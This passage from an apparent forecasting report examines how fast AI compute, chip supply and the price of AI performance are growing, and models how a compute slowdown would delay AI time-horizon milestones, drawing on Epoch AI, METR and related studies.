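OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so the extra lead time would delay the cluster by less than two years if it were added only once. The delay is about five years because the extra lead time accumulates with each round of investment. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could give training a larger share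 of their chips.

Epoch AI itself raised several objections. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. Companies can also build faster. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. And companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its projection adds a year for each tenfold increase, but in its closing discussion it gives eight months as the main estimate and four as plausible.

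### What has happened since October 2025

The leading developers have sped up their spending on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical capacity has doubled every 10 months.

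Investors did not wait as long as the argument requires. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, and found lenders before its sales rose sharply. Developers could also shorten the wait by renting existing capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which belong to its competitor xAI.

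Epoch AI was probably wrong about when the slowdown would begin, but it may still be right that longer lead times will cause one. No single developer has yet needed a $300 billion round of investment, the level at which it would have to wait for new chip factories. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they will no longer be able to avoid the industry's lead times by renting. If OpenAI's compute spending keeps tripling, it will pass $1 trillion a year in 2029, about what the four big cloud companies together are likely to invest in 2027.

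Earlier predictions of a slowdown have a mixed record. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged it almost certain that compute could not keep growing as it had in the 2010s, because of cost, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. Its example of a 600,000-fold increase between a 2012 model and a 2020 model implies growth of about 5.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI still measures growth of about 5-fold a year.

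AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* was more accurate. It analyzed supply bottlenecks and projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by December 2027. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year from there, it will reach 100 million between June and October 2027.

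### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI processor combines a logic chip with stacks of fast memory. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough for data to move quickly between them. The scarcest of the three limits how many processors the industry can ship, so spending more on logic chips does little while memory or packaging is short.

Memory now makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. A memory shortage could explain the increase, but newer chips may also carry more memory. The need for new factories is clearer. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's logic chips, produced one or two million H100s in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions of processors.

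Output can still jump within a few months. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Customers compete with research

Much of this demand comes from inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tests whether supply can keep up by estimating how many tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce running a large open model. These chips provide about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, they could write about 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million in response to the very long requests common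 in work by AI agents. Epoch AI put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so demand from agents may already have exceeded what these chips could supply.

Token supply for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process grows about 10-fold. This comparison probably overstates the shortage, because the tenfold figure counts tokens from models of every size, and small models increasingly do work that once needed a large one. Capacity for agents has also grown faster than Epoch AI first estimated. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had increased 4.6-fold over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Even so, Anthropic has reduced usage limits at peak hours, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big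 Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

When compute is short, serving more customers leaves fewer chips for research. If a company's total compute tripled in a year, but customer demand cut research's share from the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example to 50 percent, research compute would grow only 2.3-fold. Research also needs more inference. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month.

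AI companies also use their revenue to pay for more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, while its annualized spending on compute that quarter was close to $40 billion. That revenue was enough to cover all of its compute, including compute for research. OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $40 billion in August, less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute that year, so it still needed investors.

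When customer demand surges, an AI company can move chips from research to inference right away, but new chips arrive only after it has earned the money, ordered them and found somewhere to put them. A surge can therefore slow research for some months and speed it up later. A fall in demand doesn't always free chips for research. Some inference runs on cloud partners' machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may be unable to move that capacity to research.

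### If investment falls

Shareholders have begun to object to the spending. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its third-quarter results and Amazon's fell about 7 percent, but neither company reduced its spending plans. By the end of September, Google had signed $924 billion of purchase commitments, so deliveries might take time to fall even if it suddenly changed strategy.

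Lower investment would slow the growth of compute long before it reduced the amount in use. Suppose the world's stock tripled in the past year, so that two thirds of it is less than a year old, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. If spending stays level, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. If spending halves, the stock still grows about 1.5-fold in the first year. These figures exclude the retirement of old chips, which should matter little at first because Google, for example, expects its servers to last six years.

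The largest cloud companies could keep investing even if lenders withdrew. Their capital spending is now about equal to their operating cash flow, so they could sustain today's level and raise it as fast as their cash flow grows. Cash flow has grown 23 percent a year, compared with 70 percent for capital spending, and its growth might slow if demand for AI also fell. Developers and smaller data-center companies that depend on outside money would have to cut back much sooner.

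Their chips would remain usable. If Anthropic defaulted on its TPU lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, and another company could run them. A developer with steady revenue might gain from a crash, because rents would fall and it could buy compute that others had given up.

Guarantees like Broadcom's would also spread the losses, since a supplier would have to cover its customers' debts just as its own sales were falling. Moltzen points out that pension funds, insurers and banks hold much of the debt. If they lost money on existing data centers, they would probably charge higher interest on loans for new ones or refuse to lend.

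## How fast are chips and AI performance getting cheaper?

Even if spending on compute stopped growing, developers would get more for their money every year. How much more depends on which cost is falling:

| What gets cheaper | What the comparison holds fixed | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The amount of arithmetic | about 1.5× |
| Training a model | The model's performance | about 3×, with estimates from 2× to 10× |
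| Using a model | The score on a benchmark | about 13×, with estimates from zero to 900× |

To project effective compute, forecasters need to know how fast computation and training are getting cheaper. The price of using a model gets more attention because it falls so fast, but that decline mainly shows how quickly existing abilities become cheap.

### Chips

Hardware price-performance doubles about every 21 months at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year. That rate is based on purchase prices, so developers who rent hardware may see none of the gain for a while, as happened in early 2026.

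A chip's speed in FLOP per second is also an incomplete guide to how much inference it can do, because memory can limit its output. A language model first processes the whole request at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for each token. Epoch AI modeled both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, for which each fetch is 500 gigabytes. Serving many users together lets the chips use each fetch for all of them. With short requests, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs about 870 simultaneous users in Epoch AI's model before arithmetic rather than memory limits its output.

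Faster memory or better software can let a chip produce more tokens even if it performs no more FLOP per second. For example, in speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold on the same hardware.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied this index to chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could thus do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. FLOP per dollar therefore probably understates how fast hardware for agents is getting cheaper, though memory, which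 makes up a growing share of a chip's cost, may offset part of the gain.

Other testers have begun to measure chips on realistic work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now runs coding-agent traffic on over 1,000 chips of many types, alongside its older tests with requests of fixed length. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and hardware, counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while each still responds quickly enough. This measure is more useful to a company that is short of power.

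### Algorithms

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated it by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published systems. It put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill has argued that the true gain may be about ten times smaller, or twofold a year, because newer models also used more compute and the two effects are hard to separate.

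Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls threefold a year because of better training techniques and better data. A single model can far exceed this trend. DeepSeek's v3 became the best open model of its time with a tenth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3, the next best.

These rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by replacing a small language model's modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. The modern components together cut compute by less than 10-fold. Published estimates for improvements the researchers didn't test added less than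 another 10-fold. At small scale, all these improvements could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained a series of larger models with two designs: the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The benefit of a later change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data also grows with scale. When the results are extended to the amounts of compute used in 2023, these two changes explain 88 percent of the gains that they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

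This depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The reconstructed gains also total 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a negligible effect of scale in its own data. But published models differ in many ways at once, so a controlled experiment is better evidence, at least for the switch to Transformers.

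*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple way to see what is at stake. Effective compute multiplies training compute by the gains from algorithms, however large those gains are. An extreme form of dependence on scale would instead be

*capability = the smaller of (algorithms, training compute) × training compute*

If training compute is 100, then under this formula, improving algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them again to 200 does not increase capability until compute grows. A limit on compute would then also limit what better algorithms could achieve, even if AI did all the research.

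The same paper offers a less restrictive explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew they would have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that help at a fixed scale instead, and might find them. The historical data can't settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

### The price of a fixed score

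Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the lowest price at which AI could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different times over the past three years. That price fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

The best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. That drop is unusually steep, since at 13-fold a year the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time.

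Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that prices fall 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that AI companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Prices also fell faster for mathematics problems (16- to 19-fold a year) than for game puzzles (7- to 10-fold). The decline is not always smooth. According to TechSpot (2026), the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in the middle of 2026.

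By Roodman's measure, AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than compute and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These multiples compare logarithms, so compute took about six years to become 13 times cheaper, while AI takes one. Compute therefore became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, compared with 1.9 times for DNA sequencing and 1.15 times for batteries.

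The comparison is between AI's first few years and much longer histories. Roodman's series for compute runs from 1940 to 2001, so it excludes modern AI chips, but its average rate is almost the same as Epoch AI's rate for those chips. AI hardware is getting cheaper about as fast as computers did in the twentieth century, and most of the 13-fold figure comes from factors other than cheaper hardware.

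### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have reached very different numbers, including Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues in *The Price of Progress* (2025), Zhu in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), and an earlier team at Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Price per token at a given score | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13× |
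| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, at a given score | 5× to 10× |
| Zhu | Listed prices across the market, adjusted for quality | 2× |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | none |

Much of the gap between Epoch AI's first estimate and the later ones comes from whether they count the tokens used per answer. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens each model used on the test. They also started in April 2024, a year later than Epoch AI, so they missed the earliest price cuts.

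The choice of performance level matters about as much. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the worst-scoring group. Any average therefore depends on how many recently reached scores it includes. The modest gap between their result and Roodman's may reflect both this and Roodman's later data, which include the price cuts of 2026.

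Zhu's rate is probably so much lower because it covers more of the market. Roodman follows whichever model is cheapest at each moment, while Zhu used 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. Many of those models are poor value, and their sellers don't always cut prices when a better model appears. Gundlach and colleagues' rate fell by almost half when they included models that were not the best value at the time. Roodman's rate is the better guide for a developer that always switches to the cheapest suitable model, while Zhu's is better for estimating what typical customers pay.

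Zhu's result for completed tasks is harder to reconcile with Roodman's, because both account for the number of tokens used. Zhu found that reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. A customer who switches to a reasoning model may pay as much per task as before but get better work, even though an answer of the old quality has become far cheaper.

All of these estimates could be distorted if benchmark questions leak into training data, because a small, cheap model can then match a score without matching the ability behind it. Zhu checked for this by removing benchmarks with signs of leakage. This hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds the size of the quality-adjusted fall of 0.73 log points (about a halving). Roodman's estimate could be similarly sensitive.

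Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the decline comes from better technology. They measured the trend for open-weight models alone, meaning models whose parameters are public. Anyone with enough chips can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they found a remaining decline of about threefold a year, similar to the estimates for training.

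### Why the frontier does not approach at the same rate

If hardware improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the same AI performance becomes about 4.5 times cheaper each year. To reach Roodman's 13-fold figure, prices must fall by a further factor of almost three. Shrinking profit margins could explain some of this, as could distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Neither helps much in building a model better than the best one available, and distillation works only after someone has paid for the large model.

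Confusing the two rates would make a forecast's predicted date too early. In the worked example at the start, using 13-fold instead of 4.2-fold for hardware and algorithms combined would shorten the wait from 2.9 years to 2.

Frontier models have become more expensive to train, because developers use cheaper compute to train larger models instead of saving the money. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and that costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which implies about $750 million in 2025 and $2.6 billion in 2026. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would cost about $560 million at Epoch AI's 2023 price for compute, adjusted for two years of hardware progress. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, not records of what any company paid.

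Using the best models has not become cheaper either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running new models on a benchmark, regardless of their scores, stayed level or rose. For some models, one run of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

The falling price of existing AI performance can understate progress at the frontier as well as overstate it. Hernandez and Brown, whose work Cotra relied on, point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that researchers can measure how much compute an ability takes only once some model has it. Older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach that ability, and the data leave out the work that made it possible. They think efficiency may often improve faster before an ability appears than afterwards.

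### How cheaper AI can still bring the frontier closer

Lower prices can raise the revenue that pays for new compute, but only if use grows by more than the price falls. A company that cut its price 13-fold would need over 13 times as much use to earn more. Cheap tokens create new uses, and some customers spend their savings on better models. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute to raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones. In that case, the extra revenue would go mainly to the companies with the best models.

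Developers also use their own models. At Roodman's average rate, a fixed inference budget pays for 13 times as many agents of a given ability after a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that almost 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models. Such agents would speed up research only where it needs more of the kind of work that cheap models can do.

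Falling prices matter more when an ability is new and expensive. Models often first solve harder tasks by writing very long chains of reasoning, which makes each attempt expensive. Epoch AI argues that this high cost may not last, because the cost of a given ability drops so quickly. If a day's work by an Automated Coder initially cost $1,000 and the price fell 75-fold per year, the rate Roodman found for new levels of performance, the same work would cost about $13 a year later. A company could then use it throughout its research instead of only on a few important problems.

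Falling training costs let more groups reach a given level of AI performance. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, a result that costs $100 million today would cost $22 million in one year and about $1 million in three. This decline also weakens any law that relies on a fixed compute threshold. These figures may overstate the savings for small developers. If the best new methods help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, most of the gain goes to companies that already have the most compute.

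AI capability has spread quickly. Open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones in June 2026, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills such as hacking. In 2025, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The low cost of using open models can matter as much as their ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

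More competitors could speed up progress in frontier AI by trying more ideas and forcing the leading companies to keep improving their models. They could also make the next model harder to finance. If a free alternative appears after four months, a company has little time to charge a premium for a model that cost billions to train.

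## How much later would AI milestones arrive if compute grew more slowly?

If compute grew at half its exponential rate, for example twofold a year instead of fourfold, AI milestones could take twice as long to arrive. This follows from a model that Whitfill and colleagues built in November 2025, in which the time horizon of AI systems grows in proportion to their developers' compute. The model depends on a strong assumption about what limits research, and time horizons have since grown faster than it would predict from the growth of compute.

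### Why time horizon would follow compute

The model starts with two equations:

*Y = F(A × C)*

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

In the first formula, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from algorithmic progress, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into time horizon. In the second, dA/dt, the speed at which algorithms improve, is proportional to the expression on the right. E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

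Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Every improvement raises A, which lowers the growth rate unless experimental compute, E, grows too. Growth can therefore stay steady only if A^β and E^λ grow at the same rate, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

The first equation makes the growth of time horizon equal to the growth of training compute plus the growth of A, multiplied by a number γ. This is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the two equations combine into one:

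*growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute*

Time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times as much training compute and no change in algorithms would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also rose tenfold, the resulting improvements in algorithms would eventually make it 7.7 times as long. Training compute and experimental compute therefore matter about equally. A treaty that froze the size of training runs but let experimental compute grow at its old rate would still cut the growth of the time horizon roughly in half.

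The change would take time because algorithmic progress takes some months to adjust to a new rate of compute growth, and developers then have to train a model before anyone benefits from a better method. The equations include only the first lag.

Two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other. Developers' staff and revenue also grew over these years, and a model with either as the driver might fit just as well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on the trends.

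### A test on two families of models

If the model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for AI systems trained with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that differ in compute but use nearly the same training methods. For Qwen, the researchers estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they used METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does, and they advise giving those results less weight.

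The 30 data points span about four orders of magnitude of compute. Fitting a single slope to both families and all the benchmarks gives an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on straight, parallel lines.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, which raised R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens toward the top fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972. They consider the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two model families and shows some signs of diminishing returns.

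The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can show what additional training compute does but not whether additional experiments produce better algorithms, which is the other half of the argument. Even the measured effect of training compute is imprecise. Combined with METR's trend, the measured slope implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, in line with other estimates, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

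### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues had to estimate how compute changes over time. They reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and took its future spending from the company's own projections to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that hardware price-performance would keep improving at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing as fast as in the last year of the projections.

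On this path OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The timing is similar to that of other arguments for a slowdown, such as the one from lead times in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The results depend heavily on the milestone:

- AI completes week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability two years later than it would without the slowdown.
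- It completes month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.
- It completes month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later.

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because it starts partway through. AI reaches the easier milestones mostly during the years of fast growth, while more of the wait for the harder ones falls in the slow years. The gaps between milestone dates imply that time horizon doubles about every 18 to 24 months in the slow period, instead of every seven months.

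Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring longer tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons were about five times shorter at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent. A model can't close that gap just by becoming more consistent on tasks it sometimes completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had always succeeded at the mixed third, it would have reached only 67 percent.

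Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced the straight line with the flattening one, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven, because each doubling then needed more compute than the last. They regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase. The AI Futures Project's view that later doublings are easier implies something like increasing returns.

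Some evidence suggests that earlier doublings were easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may overstate how much time horizons grow with compute. But Fithian also found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises about evenly with each doubling of task length. A constant γ would produce this pattern, so it doesn't support either kind of bend.

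### Halved growth at today's pace

AI models can do much longer tasks now than when the forecast was made. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured could do tasks of about five hours at 50 percent reliability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls guessing that this figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released within weeks of that guess scored about 12 hours. By November, Faisal (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at about a work week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, with time horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

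Suppose that the week is 40 hours at 50 percent reliability, and that the time horizon at 80 percent is still five times shorter, or 8 hours. A month of work is 167 hours, which is 2.06 doublings from 40. At 3.6 months each, that takes 7.4 months. If compute growth halves and the model is right, each doubling takes 7.2 months, and the wait becomes 14.8 months. The same calculation for other milestones gives:

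| Milestone | Wait at today's pace | Delay if growth halves now | Delay if growth halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50 percent reliability | 7 months | 7 months | none |
| Month-long tasks, 80 percent | 16 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| Year-long tasks, 50 percent | 20 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| Year-long tasks, 80 percent | 29 months | 29 months | 17 months |

If compute growth halved now, the remaining wait for each milestone would double. If it halved a year from now, milestones more than a year away would be delayed by 12 months less, and nearer ones would not be delayed at all. A policy that takes a year to affect the supply of chips would therefore come too late to delay AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability, but it could still delay AI that completes year-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by almost a year and a half.

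Faster progress also shortens the delay from a slowdown. If task length doubled every seven months, as in METR's original trend, halving growth now would delay year-long tasks at 50 percent reliability by 40 months, compared with 20 months at today's pace. Starting from today's pace, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in early 2028 even if growth halved. That is earlier than the 2029 date Whitfill and colleagues gave for no slowdown.

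### How much depends on research labor

In the model's second equation, Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, leaving out researchers. They consider this assumption plausible, and it also simplifies the mathematics. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

In an appendix, they add human researchers, using an earlier estimate that gives labor about two thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research and compute one third. This changes the result only slightly, because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year and so contributed little of the growth, despite their larger weight. If hiring continues at that pace while compute growth halves, the growth of time horizon falls by 45 percent instead of 50. If hiring slows in step with compute, which is possible because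 the same investors pay for both, the reduction is again 50 percent.

The model could also be wrong about algorithms altogether. At the other extreme, they would keep improving at their old rate whatever happened to compute, and a slowdown would act only through the size of training runs. With the paper's values, halving compute growth would then reduce the growth of time horizon by about 26 percent. The delay to year-long tasks at 50 percent reliability shows how much is at stake:

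| What limits algorithmic progress | Fall in time-horizon growth | Delay to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50 percent | 20 months |
| Compute and staff, with hiring unchanged | 45 percent | 17 months |
| Nothing that the slowdown affects | 26 percent | 7 months |

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This counts against the idea that experimental compute is the only input to progress, since extra labor, whether human or AI, would then have had no effect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate compares progress since October 2025 with the preceding year and a half, and has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times. Tom Davidson infers that labor has roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. But in *Updates from METR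 report*, Davidson (2026) also thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that part of the increase came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations.

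### Has compute growth kept up with time horizons?

Since the forecast came out, compute spending has grown about as fast as, or faster than, OpenAI's plans suggested for the years before 2028. If OpenAI tripled its spending in 2026 as planned and price-performance improved at its usual rate, its compute grew about 4.5-fold, or somewhat less if it rented many chips at this year's higher prices. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's time horizon and research compute grew at nearly the same rate. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, time horizon would therefore double about every five and a half months.

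The actual figure of 3.6 months is equivalent to 10-fold growth a year. Compute growth alone would then explain about two thirds of the pace, measured in doublings. How much a slowdown would matter depends on what explains the rest:

- If it comes from a source that needs no additional compute, halving compute growth would reduce the growth of time horizon by about a third. Year-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would arrive 10 months late instead of 20.
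- If it comes from developers shifting compute into reinforcement learning, it may be temporary, since they can't increase its share forever. The pace would then fall back toward the growth of compute even without a policy.
- If it comes from AI doing research, it may continue, though the AI systems also need chips to run on.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, favors the third explanation for Anthropic. She concludes from METR's findings that the company has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires the pace to double, plausibly because of AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. That explanation can't fully account for time horizons, which were already doubling about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, before the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

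This evidence suggests that proportionality held poorly in the years around the forecast's publication, and that time horizons can grow much faster than compute for at least two years. It doesn't test the slowdown itself, which the forecast placed around 2028.

### One company's compute

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI because it had the most available data on both compute and time horizons, and they call the scenario mainly illustrative. One company's spending plan is a weak basis for dating an industry milestone, because plans change with revenue and investor sentiment, and the milestone arrives when any company first reaches it. If OpenAI's compute spending grew more slowly while Anthropic kept quadrupling its own, OpenAI's models would take longer to manage month-long tasks, but the industry as a whole might not.

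The delays therefore apply best to a slowdown that affects all the leading developers, such as a worldwide chip shortage or a regulation that covers every company. For other cases, Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a path of time horizons. The tool also assumes the proportional rule, so it can't show what happens if that rule is wrong.

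### Uncertain starting points

Uncertainty in METR's time-horizon measurements limits how precisely anyone can estimate these delays. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results in November. But the human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

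The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If compute growth halved now, an error of that size in the starting time horizon would change each delay in the example above by about four months.

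A much larger uncertainty is whether METR's tasks resemble the work that AI developers need done. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that employees gave to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with several hours in estimates that extrapolate METR's results for the same models. One objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect AI would fall short of 80 percent.

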